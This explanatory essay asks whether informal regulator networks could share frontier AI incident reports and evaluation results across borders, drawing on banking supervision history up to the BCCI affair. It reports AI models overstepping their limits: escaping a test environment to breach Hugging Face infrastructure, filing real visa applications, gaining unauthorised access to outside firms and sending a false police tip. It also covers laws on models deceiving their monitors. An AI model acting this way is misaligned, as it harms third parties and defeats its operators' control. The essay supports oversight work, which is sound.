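# Can informal regulator networks carry frontier AI incident and capability information across borders?

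## What regulator networks are and what they would carry

A regulator network is a standing arrangement in which agencies of different countries deal directly with each other, usually without a treaty. Bank supervisors, securities regulators and competition authorities have used such networks for decades to exchange confidential information about firms that operate in many countries. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, poses a similar problem. An agency in one country may learn that a model has done serious damage inside a customer's computer systems, or that a model still in testing has a dangerous new ability. People in dozens of other countries may be using that model, or may be about to, and agencies there need a way to find out what the first agency has learned.

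The developer's home authority, where the firm is based, is the most likely to know first. A host authority, where the firm also does business, has a public to protect but may have no access to the developer's tests and no power to demand it. In AI, neither authority need be a regulator. Several governments have set up AI safety or security institutes to test advanced models, but most of these institutes cannot compel a developer to do anything. Some already belong to their own network, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025.

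### Networks, treaties and declarations

In *A New World Order*, the legal scholar Anne-Marie Slaughter (2004) defines a network as "a pattern of regular and purposive relations among like government units" across borders. The phrase "like government units" is important because it means that counterpart agencies deal with each other directly, as when one bank supervisor phones another. When states make a treaty, they act as single entities. Foreign ministries negotiate, often for years, states ratify, and a secretariat then presses governments to comply.

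A leaders' declaration is also informal, but it works at a higher level than a regulator network. Heads of government can promise to cooperate on AI risks, and the promise may carry political weight, but someone still has to settle which office sends which file to whom. Manulak and Snidal draw this distinction in *The Supply of Informal International Governance*, between networks of agencies and higher-level informal organisations of governments. By their count, the higher-level bodies grew from 27 in 1990 to more than 140, while formal intergovernmental organisations grew only from 320 to 340.

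Regulator networks in banking, securities and competition developed where there were no treaties. Pierre-Hugues Verdier recounts in *Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* (2009) that the first serious attempt at a global competition regime failed with the Havana Charter in 1947, as did later attempts to revive the idea. National regulators still supervise international banks, and overlapping national laws still govern cross-border securities deals.

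### What "informal" means

Networks usually work through memoranda of understanding (MoUs), which are written arrangements that state what agencies intend to do. MoUs are not legally binding, so an agency cannot take another to court for turning down a request. The Carnegie Endowment's *Governing Global Economy Through Government Networks* (2000) described the MoU as the fastest-growing international legal instrument of the previous fifteen years.

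These networks are informal, but officials who hold a firm's secrets are still bound by their own country's confidentiality law, and no MoU can release them from it. To share those secrets, they need a legal gateway, which is a provision of domestic law that lets an agency pass confidential information to a specified type of recipient for a stated use. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) encountered this problem early. Slaughter reports that when a foreign authority lacked the domestic powers an MoU assumed, the SEC generally asked it to obtain legislation.

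Gateways and MoUs usually come with conditions. A use limit restricts what the recipient may do with the information, for example by ruling out its use in a prosecution. Other conditions govern onward transfer, which means passing the information to a third party such as a ministry or an intelligence service. The promise between the agencies is informal, but binding law in each country sets the permission to share and the penalty for sharing wrongly.

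An informal network can still be organised and influential. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision has a charter, an oversight body and a secretariat, although the charter is not a treaty and the Committee has no legal personality. Its standards have nonetheless entered domestic law well beyond its membership, as *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in the Postcrisis International Governance* records.

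### Three working models

The Basel Committee brings together central banks and bank supervisors to set standards and exchange information on emerging risks. It has 45 members from 28 jurisdictions, according to KNF, the Polish financial supervisor. Under its *Charter*, its decisions have no legal force. Confidential work on a single international bank happens mainly in a supervisory college, a standing group of the supervisors responsible for different parts of that bank.

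The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO) dates from the 1980s and coordinates securities regulation and enforcement among its many members. Members ask each other for evidence in fraud and market-abuse cases under a common memorandum.

Fourteen competition authorities founded the International Competition Network (ICN) in 2001. It now has more than a hundred members, according to BWB, the Austrian competition authority. Each authority decides whether and how to follow the ICN's recommendations, according to the network's own account, *What is the ICN?* Agencies that review the same merger often rely on a waiver, a firm's written consent for one agency to discuss the firm's confidential information with another.

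### What networks can and cannot do

Scholars have disagreed for more than twenty years about how much arrangements like these can achieve. Slaughter favors them because officials who do the same job in different countries share expertise, can act quickly and flexibly, and get to know one another. She describes networks as "bearers of reputation" because members learn how each colleague behaves and each has a professional reputation to protect. She supports this with research on close-knit groups, such as sheep farmers and diamond merchants, who follow common rules without going to court because they meet often and fear ostracism.

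The Basel Committee is her clearest example. Its founders limited each member to two representatives, and the members had only mutual monitoring and peer pressure to hold each other to what they agreed.

In a 2002 article on securities, antitrust and environmental regulators, Kal Raustiala drew on economics to argue that each agency that joins a regulator network and answers requests makes membership more useful to the rest, just as a telephone becomes more useful as more people own one. Slaughter reports that he also found that networks made possible some cooperation that would not otherwise have happened, built up agencies in weaker states, and spread the rules of strong regulators. One securities regulator told him that the SEC's networking spread the "regulatory gospel" of American securities law.

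The telephone comparison may fit frontier AI less well than it fits securities regulation. Any securities regulator may one day hold a bank record that a regulator abroad needs, but only a few countries are home to frontier developers. A new member of an AI network might therefore mostly receive information rather than supply it.

Slaughter writes that she cannot support her claims of impact systematically and has to generalise from clusters of examples. She also concedes that governments are reluctant to censure one another, which makes expulsion a poor threat. She puts more hope in conditions for entry, and suggests that members might cut off a rule-breaker's access to information the network has collected.

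Verdier disagrees with her about what regulators are free to do. In a summary of his article for the law blog Opinio Juris (2009), he argues that domestic law and politics tie regulators to domestic interests, so talks inside a network reproduce the conflicts between countries over who gains and who loses. Diplomats can settle such conflicts by trading a concession on fisheries for one on tariffs, but a bank supervisor can only offer concessions on banking. The members then weaken the standard, or the strongest state imposes its own. Afterwards each regulator comes under pressure to relax the standard for its own firms, and the network has no means of catching or punishing those that do.

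He tested this on banking, securities and antitrust, choosing networks that the literature widely regarded as successes. The Basel Committee's first capital accord raised bank capital around the world in the early 1990s, but banks gradually won looser treatment from their national regulators and the Committee could do little about it. Securities regulators in developed markets worked well together against fraud. But offshore financial centres, which attracted business through light and opaque regulation, had to be coerced into cooperating by powerful countries acting through bodies such as the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. Competition authorities reduced delays and procedural mismatches in merger reviews.

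David Zaring, who defends regulator networks, with reservations, objected to the standard used to judge them. In his *Response to Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* (2009), he asks whether networks fail more often than treaties do, and points to formal institutions that signed up many states and then stopped adapting. He also sees nothing second-rate about coordination, since parties to any contract expect to gain from it. But he grants that the best-established financial networks did almost nothing visible in the crisis then under way, and that the G20 group of governments took the lead instead.

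In his rejoinder, *Response to D. Zaring* (2009), Verdier argues that the right institution depends on the problem. Networks can solve coordination problems, he holds, while problems of distribution and enforcement call for more formality and more constraint on states. In *What Makes Networks Effective* (2009), Zaring admitted that scholars still could not explain why some networks succeed and others fail. Stavros Gadinis later offered a partial explanation, summarised in *Standards, Networks, and the Political Economy of International Lawmaking*, that regulators succeed when they cooperate with true peers.

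Both sides expect networks to work where interests align, so they disagree less than their tone suggests. Much of Verdier's evidence of failure also concerns common standards, which cost firms money. A government can pass on a report more easily than it can make its banks hold more capital.

His offshore centres are a difficult case because withholding information was good for their business. A government has a similar motive to withhold a report if circulating it could lose the country's leading AI developer foreign customers or expose it to foreign lawsuits. It is unclear whether the home authorities of frontier AI developers will behave more like the fraud investigators or the offshore centres, and the answer may differ with the kind of information.

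### Incident reports and capability information

An incident report is an account, given to an authority, of harm or a serious failure involving an AI system. A near miss is a failure that could have caused serious harm but did not. Capability information consists of evaluation results and related findings about what a model can do, including any dangerous capabilities.

Incident reports are usually more urgent than capability information. If a flaw in a widely used model has let an attacker into one hospital, other hospitals are exposed until someone fixes it, and a warning that arrives a month late is of little use. Capability information usually stays useful for longer. A finding that an unreleased model can help with a cyberattack is most useful to a foreign agency before the model is released or other developers reach the same level, so there may be weeks or months to share it. Once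 the model has been released or stolen, the finding is as urgent as an incident report.

Incident reports and capability information are also sensitive for different reasons. An incident report can expose a developer to lawsuits, identify victims, and describe a vulnerability that nobody has fixed yet. Capability information contains trade secrets and, if detailed enough, can help an attacker. Foreign governments can also use it to judge how far a rival's industry has advanced, so security services are likely to care who receives it.

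Information is harder to hide when more parties have it. A serious incident usually leaves traces outside the developer, with a victim, a customer or the police, and several authorities may hear of it independently. But before a model is released, perhaps only the developer and one or two outside testers know what it can do. Near misses resemble capability information in this respect, because there is no victim to complain and the developer may be the only one who knows.

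The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes three activities that people often conflate. The Forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In the paper's terms, incident reporting is a formal, one-way notice to a designated authority after a defined event, and the law usually requires it. Information sharing is a continuing exchange in several directions, which depends on trust. Incident response is containing an incident and recovering from it, in real time.

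A regulator network would link these activities. The law requires a developer to report to its home authority, but that authority then chooses whether to tell a host authority. This second step depends on regulators' willingness to share, which Slaughter and Verdier disagree about. Response also requires a staffed phone line that a host authority can call during an attack.

The Forum would leave near misses to voluntary channels. It argues that broad reporting duties make serious cases harder to spot and that firms share less when sharing exposes them to penalties. Its members would be subject to those duties, so they have an interest in keeping them narrow. The concern about penalties still deserves attention, especially across borders, because a developer may tell its home authority less if it expects twenty foreign regulators to read the file.

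Member firms of the Frontier Model Forum signed their own sharing agreement in March 2025. It covers vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern", and recipients may use the information only for listed safety and security purposes. In a May 2026 brief, the Forum called the first year's results promising but said it was still only exploring how to share with governments. Two days later, it told a workshop at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that it has no part in mandatory incident reporting. A foreign agency therefore cannot count on receiving information through the industry's channel.

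### Five tests

An AI network modelled on those for banks, securities and competition would have to pass five tests.

1. Permission. The sending agency needs a legal gateway that covers this information, this recipient and this use. An AI institute that is not a regulator may fall outside gateways written for regulators.
2. Trust. Officials must be willing to send colleagues abroad something that could embarrass or damage a firm at home. Slaughter's mechanism needs repeated contact among people who expect to meet again.
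3. Secrecy. The recipient has to keep the material from thieves, courts, journalists and other parts of its own government, and to respect use limits and the terms on onward transfer.
4. Contribution. Enough members must put information in. If two or three countries hold nearly all of it, the others need something to offer in return, or the holders need another reason to give.
5. Proof of compliance. Members need some way to tell whether the others keep their commitments. Under a common capital standard, outsiders can at least compare a country's rules with the text. A home authority that sits on a report of a near miss gives its partners nothing to compare, because they do not know that the report exists.

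## How governments come to hold incident reports and evaluation results

An agency can share only the information it holds, and nearly all the information governments hold on frontier AI starts with developers, who run the tests and keep the logs. Some jurisdictions legally require developers to report serious incidents. Elsewhere, governments depend on developers to voluntarily open their models to testers or report problems. Developers sometimes disclose incidents late. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so after *The Wall Street Journal* had asked for comment, according to Fischer and Presta's *AI Goes Off Script* (2026).

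### Legal duties in Europe and the American states

The European Union imposes the most detailed reporting duty. Article 55 of its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, to "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). Developers report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, and where appropriate to national authorities. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

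The EU AI Act requires reports "without undue delay" but sets no number of days. Specific deadlines appear in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers may sign to show that they comply with the Act. Under the Code, signatories send a first report within two days for disrupted critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. They then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). Developers that do not sign, as Meta chose not to in 2025, must still report under the Act but have no fixed deadline.

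California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Frontier developers report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the statute recognises four kinds:

- theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
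- a model's use of deception to get round its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

A risk is catastrophic under the statute only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than a billion dollars of damage.

Only the deception clause can apply before anyone is harmed, and lawmakers intended most of that restriction. A September 2025 California State Assembly analysis records that amendments narrowed certain categories of incident "to those that actually result in harm" and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

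New York similarly narrowed its RAISE Act. The version passed by the legislature in June 2025 also covered the escape of model weights and critical failures of a developer's technical controls, if they gave demonstrable evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. Later amendments aligned the Act with California's. The Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect at the beginning of 2027. Fischer and Presta found that both shorten the deadline to 72 hours but use essentially California's definition.

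### The federal demand of October 2026

No US federal statute clearly requires developers to report that a model has acted outside its limits, but the White House demanded such reports after Anthropic disclosed a failure. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how Anthropic told a model in testing to complete a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it there. Between May and August it filed 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed.

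The White House's AI task force, called the Super Intelligence Force, responded that developers must disclose incidents immediately and remedy them, as first reported in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). The task force called disclosure a national security obligation, but its statement gave no penalties or means of enforcement, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). It is therefore unclear whether a company could lawfully ignore the demand.

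| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Required contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Death or serious harm to health; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | "Without undue delay"; for signatories of the Code, 2 to 15 days, then updates every 4 weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolution | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | Relevant information and corrective measures; under the Code also the dates, harm, chain of events, model, response and root cause |
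| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | One of four kinds of critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; an appropriate authority, such as the police, for imminent danger | Date, why the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether internal use of a model was involved |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended (from the beginning of 2027) | Frontier developers | Essentially California's definition | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Date, why the incident qualifies, and a short plain description |
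| US federal demand (October 2026) | All AI companies | Incidents involving their models | Immediately | Federal government, through a process still in design | Not yet settled |

Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is responsible for designing the federal process meant to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards) and other problems (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). The Super Intelligence Force's charter, adopted on 15 October, gives the task force until about mid-February 2027 to settle how the government should handle AI. Its leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", but no new laws or rules were discussed at the meeting.

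More practical advice came that week from three federal agencies: the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) contains ten voluntary practices, the ninth of which is to notify the government. The practices are for companies that train or test AI agents, which are systems that act on their own to pursue a goal.

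The task force has since looked at victims as well as developers, discussing in November how to get critical sectors to report AI-powered cyberattacks (Constantin, *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*, 2026). The US law that underpins the sharing of cyber information was due to expire a month later. On 3 December six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed dates for hiring outside auditors, forming safety teams, setting internal controls and holding board reviews. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists no date for reporting incidents.

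The federal office that receives the reports matters because the networks Slaughter describes connect counterpart agencies. A defence undersecretary's counterparts abroad are defence officials, but the foreign agency that most needs an AI incident report may be an AI institute, a cybersecurity agency or a health ministry. The director of national intelligence chairs the task force. Reports that pass through defence and intelligence offices can still reach civilian agencies abroad, but more people will have a say in whether they do.

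### How evaluation results reach governments

Incident reporting duties give governments little information about capabilities, because a finding that a model could help someone attack a power grid is not an incident. Two of the laws provide for some capability reporting. Signatories of the EU Code give the AI Office a report on each new model's risks and safeguards, including evaluation results, around the time they put the model on the market. California's law requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of a model, according to the bill text reproduced by the law firm Sidley Austin. A summary leaves out much of what a tester would want to know, but it can cover a model that the public cannot yet use.

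The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart obtain evaluation results through agreements with developers. The US institute announced its first agreements in August 2024, with Anthropic and OpenAI, for access to major new models before and after release. Government staff run their own tests instead of relying on a report from the developer, so they may learn things about the model that the developer does not know. But the developer decides which version to offer and how long before release, and no law fixes a date. An institute that published something embarrassing, or sent it abroad without asking the developer, would risk losing its next round of access.

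The American institute has also become less separate from the rest of the government. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and sits in the Commerce Department. In November 2026 its staff were asked to report informally to a White House office, according to *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by PBS News. A developer that let scientists test an unreleased model may be more guarded if it thinks political staff will see the findings, and so may a foreign institute considering swapping results.

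Companies also publish information voluntarily, as Anthropic did in a detailed report on its models' breakouts. A public report can reach every agency in the world on the same day, without a legal gateway or limits on use. However, the developer chooses what to include and when to publish, and must leave out any vulnerability that has not been fixed. The affected government also may not hear first, or promptly, as Australia found when an OpenAI agent breached a portal for its Medicare data.

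Some capability information never leaves the industry. Frontier Model Forum members have agreed to share information with one another, but only about risks to national security and public safety, such as advanced cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A rival company may therefore learn of a dangerous capability before any government does. A government might still learn of it indirectly if a member that receives a warning tests its own model and reports what it finds. The Future of Life Institute found that the details of how members implement and use the agreement were unclear.

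### The Hugging Face breach under two laws

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped the test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models (Bastians and Herbosch, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, 2026). The affected systems were production infrastructure, meaning they served real users, according to Pană's *Modele AI de la OpenAI au compromis, în timpul unei evaluări interne* (2026). OpenAI disclosed the breach publicly, issued a technical report and allowed METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate.

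Kara notes in GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026) that California officials said the breach did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. The statute's wording helps explain why. Nobody was killed or injured, which rules out the clauses on model weights and loss of control, and the damage fell far short of what the law calls catastrophic. That leaves the deception clause, but a model can break out of a test environment by exploiting a flaw in it without deceiving anyone. Even if the models did deceive OpenAI, an official would have to find that the episode showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A reasonable person might say that it did, but a developer's lawyer could easily argue the opposite.

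In Europe, OpenAI notified the AI Office, although lawyers disagree about whether it had to. Fischer and Presta point out that the breach caused no death or injury, disrupted no critical infrastructure, infringed no fundamental right and did no serious harm to property, so it arguably falls outside the Act's definition of a serious incident. The Commission's guidance includes cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents, but it is not binding. Bastians and Herbosch conclude that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also raises doubt about whether the Act covers models that escape during testing at all.

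After the notification, the AI Office judged the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered insufficient and sent both companies requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which cites Euronews. The request to Anthropic concerned a model that had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. The AI Office has had enforcement powers since August 2026, so its requests are harder to ignore than those of an institute.

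A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another security incident, known as RubyGems, Euractiv reported in *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026). But the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI. A foreign partner that relied on the AI Office's formal reports would have found none on this incident.

The Hugging Face case shows that a host authority can know more than the home authority. OpenAI is based in California, but the state had no mandatory report to pass on, and the federal demand for disclosure came three months after the breach. The AI Office, a host authority, had received a notification and had the power to ask for more. If a network had existed in July, the most useful file might have been sent from Brussels to the United States.

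### Near misses, training and internal use

Kara argues that the Hugging Face case is typical. Agents had also infiltrated other companies and tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Although several jurisdictions already had reporting requirements, the public learned of such incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, breached companies and the developers' own announcements. He recommends that lawmakers extend the requirements to near misses and to incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.

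The federal practices from NIST, NSA and CISA contain workable definitions of control incidents and near misses. A control incident occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set, even if nobody outside the company is affected. A control near miss is an event that stopped short of this but carried a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of it. The Hugging Face breach clearly counts under these definitions, and the visa applications probably do too. But the practices are voluntary. The EU Code includes near misses only as background to a serious incident, when a developer's monitoring finds a pattern that may be connected to it.

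Near misses are worth collecting because they are more common than disasters and often have the same causes. Hoefer writes that they can show what almost fails repeatedly, rather than what failed once in an accident. Internal use also matters because developers use their newest models internally before selling them, so the first sign that a more capable generation escapes its controls is likely to appear inside the company. A foreign agency that heard of it then could prepare before the model reached its country.

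Kara's other recommendations concern what happens after a report arrives. EU rules do not require outside investigations or require developers to routinely share lessons with one another. He wants independent investigators for serious cases, rules on which data developers must preserve, and more reliable ways to trace an action to the agent that took it. He also wants developers to plan their repairs, and officials to check that the repairs were made and pass the lessons to the rest of the industry. Tracing is especially relevant across borders, because a hospital that finds an intruder in its network may not know that the intruder was an AI agent, or whose it was. Its government would then not know which country to contact.

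In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study of SB 53, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) are more patient with the existing law. They see it as a critical first step that lets companies design their own safety practices and gives officials some means to check the results. But they agree that California must ensure the government gets enough information on serious incidents, which they expect to become more frequent and more consequential. They also think the state has to decide early how to triage reports, sorting urgent ones from routine ones.

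### The case against wider duties

A good incident report takes a lot of skilled work. Someone has to preserve the logs, reconstruct what perhaps hundreds of agents did, find the root cause and write it up, and the engineers who can do this are the ones repairing the fault. A company the size of OpenAI can manage this, but it is harder for a smaller developer, and for any developer that has to report to several governments in the same week, with different forms and deadlines.

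The volume of reports is a bigger worry. Developers run enormous numbers of agents, and a broad definition of a near miss might include every failed attempt by an agent to get past an access restriction. If an authority received thousands of these reports a month, it could overlook the one that mattered, as the Frontier Model Forum warns. A network would multiply the problem, since each member might forward its reports to all the others. Under the present rules, though, the danger is too few reports. According to Fischer and Presta, no breakout so far has clearly met the American states' threshold. A regulator can also reduce the volume by requiring full reports only above a certain severity and taking near misses as a periodic summary, which would still show the pattern.

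Wider reporting duties could also make reports less candid. Hoefer observes that a frank account of what failed, what engineers knew and when they knew it is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. Companies that expect this will have lawyers write their reports. Aviation deals with this problem by having pilots report to an agency that cannot punish them. NASA collects confidential reports of close calls for the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, and removes the names. An AI institute without enforcement powers could collect incident reports in the same way.

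Kara proposes a trial of safe harbours, which shield companies from some penalties if they report early. The White House task force has similarly urged agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. But an American safe harbour cannot bind a regulator in Brussels or a court in Sydney. A developer that reported under one could lose its protection as soon as its home authority shared the file, unless the recipient agreed to the same limits on using it.

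A more general objection is that lawmakers may write the wrong categories into law while the technology is still changing. Singer and colleagues call this an evidence dilemma, because rules written too early can entrench bad policy and rules written too late leave society exposed. This is a good argument against elaborate rules on how to build a model, but a weaker one against reporting requirements, which would give governments the evidence they lack.

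### Why reports are hard to compare

Even if the AI Office, California and Washington exchanged incident reports, they would struggle to say whether AI incidents were rising or which reported incident was worst, because they define incidents differently. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), there was no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. That article defines incidents as events that caused real-world harm or could have done so. European and Californian law also define them mainly by harm, with different thresholds, while the federal practices define them by whether an agent broke its operator's limits. The visa applications are a control incident under the federal definition but would be hard to fit under California's.

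It is also unclear how to count incidents. Twenty visa applications could be one incident because a single fault caused them all, two because one came in May and nineteen in August, or twenty. The Hugging Face breach could generate two reports, one from OpenAI about an agent that escaped and one from Hugging Face about an intruder. An agency that received both through different partners might take them for separate events. Whether an event should be reported can also depend on its cause. The federal practices do not treat an agent's misbehaviour as a control incident if an outsider's hidden instructions directed it, whereas the task force also wants reports of jailbreaks and hacks.

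Reporting deadlines can run from an incident or from its discovery. In another case that Hoefer describes, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, Anthropic detected it in late September, and the department heard about it in early October. A rule that counts from discovery would treat this as fairly prompt, but the police counted from the event and complained of a delay of roughly two months. A developer with poor monitoring can therefore meet every deadline that counts from discovery and still report long after the incident. A network that compared members by how quickly they reported after discovery would reward them for not looking for incidents.

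Reports also vary in length and depth. California asks for a short, plain description of the incident. A signatory of the EU Code works towards a root-cause analysis, although its first report may contain little of it. If two agencies exchanged these reports, one would receive less information than it gave.

The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries that develops common policy standards, has proposed a partial remedy. Its *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* (2025) lists 29 criteria for describing an incident, including what happened and when, the type and severity of the harm, who was harmed, the economic setting and the AI system involved. If the AI Office and California both recorded these, software could match two accounts of one event and sort thousands of reports by type of harm. Officials could also see which entries were blank in a foreign report. Agencies could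 adopt the framework without changing their laws, since it covers only how they record incidents they already know about.

The OECD's common reporting format would leave the largest gaps open because it does not oblige anyone to report. California would have had no mandatory report on Hugging Face to put into it. Severity ratings and root causes are also unreliable if the developer supplies them and nobody checks. The framework suits a wide range of AI harms, many of them public and minor, but has no procedures for handling a trade secret or a vulnerability that has not been fixed.

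Evaluation results would need a separate form because they describe what a model can do rather than something it has done. Two institutes can test the same model and reach different conclusions if one gives it better tools or spends longer drawing out its abilities. A score sent abroad is of little use unless the recipient also knows which version the testers had, whether its safeguards were on, what tools it could use and how much effort they put into the testing.

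## Bank supervisors and standing groups around one firm

Bank supervisors have spent fifty years working out who should tell whom about a firm that operates in many countries, and they learned mostly from bank collapses. Sometimes no supervisor was watching part of the failed bank, and sometimes one supervisor knew about the trouble but had not told the others. The resulting arrangements deal with individual firms, so they are a closer model for sharing AI incident reports and evaluation results than the Basel Committee's capital standards are.

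### From Herstatt to consolidated supervision

Herstatt, a medium-sized German bank, traded heavily in foreign currencies. When it collapsed in 1974, the New York interbank market came to a standstill and several other institutions almost failed, according to Citéco's *Collapse of the Herstatt Bank in Germany*. That autumn the central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a club of rich countries, set up the Basel Committee. The committee's *Report on the supervision of banks' foreign establishments* (1975), known as the Concordat, gave national authorities guidelines for cooperating to supervise banks' offices abroad.

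Herstatt's failure led to the Concordat less directly than one might assume from the dates. Charles Goodhart, who wrote a history of the Committee, finds that the governors were worried more about the turmoil in currency markets and the future of international capital flows than about how home and host supervisors should divide their work.

Gaps in cross-border supervision became a larger concern after 1982, when the Italian bank Banco Ambrosiano collapsed with large debts in a Luxembourg holding company. Italian supervisors could not examine that company, and Luxembourg did not supervise it because it was not legally a bank. The Basel Committee's *Principles for the supervision of banks' foreign establishments* (1983) replaced the Concordat and added the principle of consolidated supervision. Under this principle, supervisors cannot be satisfied that a bank is sound unless they can examine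 all of its business worldwide.

Both texts were only recommendations, which Committee members agreed to work towards with the means they had. One bank was already operating outside them with little difficulty.

### BCCI and the college that nobody led

The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) opened in 1972 and grew to about $20 billion in assets, with operations in 69 countries. A Luxembourg holding company owned the group's two main banks, one chartered in Luxembourg and one in the Cayman Islands, while managers ran most of the business from London. Luxembourg law exempted holding companies from supervision, according to *The Federal Reserve's Views on BCCI* (Corrigan, Mattingly and Taylor, 1991), the US central bank's testimony to Congress. BCCI also used different auditors for the two banks until late 1987, so neither auditor saw the whole group.

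No supervisor wanted to take the lead. Luxembourg was formally responsible for BCCI, but 98 per cent of the group's activity took place outside its jurisdiction. *The Regulators*, a chapter of the report that Senators John Kerry and Hank Brown wrote for the US Senate, describes Luxembourg's attempts to pass the role to others. In 1985 Luxembourg suggested that the Bank of England require BCCI to set up a separate British company, which would have made the Bank the lead supervisor. The Bank discouraged the idea. Brian Quinn, an executive director of the Bank, later told members of parliament: "You become lead regulator of an organisation you believe you can regulate."

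That December, Bank of England officials spent a week at BCCI's London offices. One of them wrote that he was "absolutely certain" the real head office was there and that the Bank was in effect BCCI's prime supervisor. He then proposed offering BCCI a better legal status for its British branches if it moved its head office out of the building.

Luxembourg turned to a college of supervisors as a second-best solution. Officials from Luxembourg, the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Spain first met in spring 1988. According to a Treasury answer in Hansard (1991), the record of the British Parliament, they began then because BCCI had appointed Price Waterhouse to audit the whole group a few months earlier, which made joint monitoring easier.

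BCCI executives and the auditors attended the first meeting. Thomas Bingham, the judge who led the British inquiry, found that the supervisors discussed BCCI's very large loans without examining them in detail or asking for a timetable to reduce them. They also briefly discussed CCAH, the holding company of the American banking group First American. The Federal Reserve had let CCAH buy that group in 1981 after assurances that BCCI was not paying for it. In fact, BCCI was secretly acquiring CCAH's shares through front men.

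At the end of the meeting, participants discussed adding new members, perhaps including the United States. Swaleh Naqvi, a senior BCCI executive, objected that such a large college would be unmanageable. He had good reason to keep the Americans out, because the Federal Reserve would have recognised what the CCAH loans meant.

In spring 1989 Price Waterhouse told the college that some of BCCI's largest borrowers were paying neither interest nor principal. Neither Luxembourg nor the Bank of England proposed any specific action, and the auditors approved the accounts. From outside, the college looked reassuring. When a member of parliament asked whether anyone was supervising BCCI properly, John Major, then chancellor of the exchequer, replied that a college handled overall supervision of the group, according to the John Major Archive.

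Meanwhile, the Federal Reserve was searching for the same loans. It had heard in late 1988 that BCCI owned First American but had no documents to prove it. In autumn 1989, a Luxembourg supervisor mentioned informally that BCCI had lent money to some CCAH shareholders, though he did not know what for. When the Federal Reserve asked him to find out, he had trouble getting the information. The Cayman supervisor said he had no relevant records.

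In April 1990 Price Waterhouse told the Bank of England that some BCCI transactions were "false and deceitful". The Bank agreed to a rescue by the government of Abu Dhabi, BCCI's main shareholder, and kept the findings quiet. Its governor later explained that a hint of doubt from the Bank would be "the kiss of death" for any bank. Kerry and Brown found that the Bank also withheld information the Federal Reserve had requested about the lending against CCAH shares, which delayed a full American investigation by about eight months.

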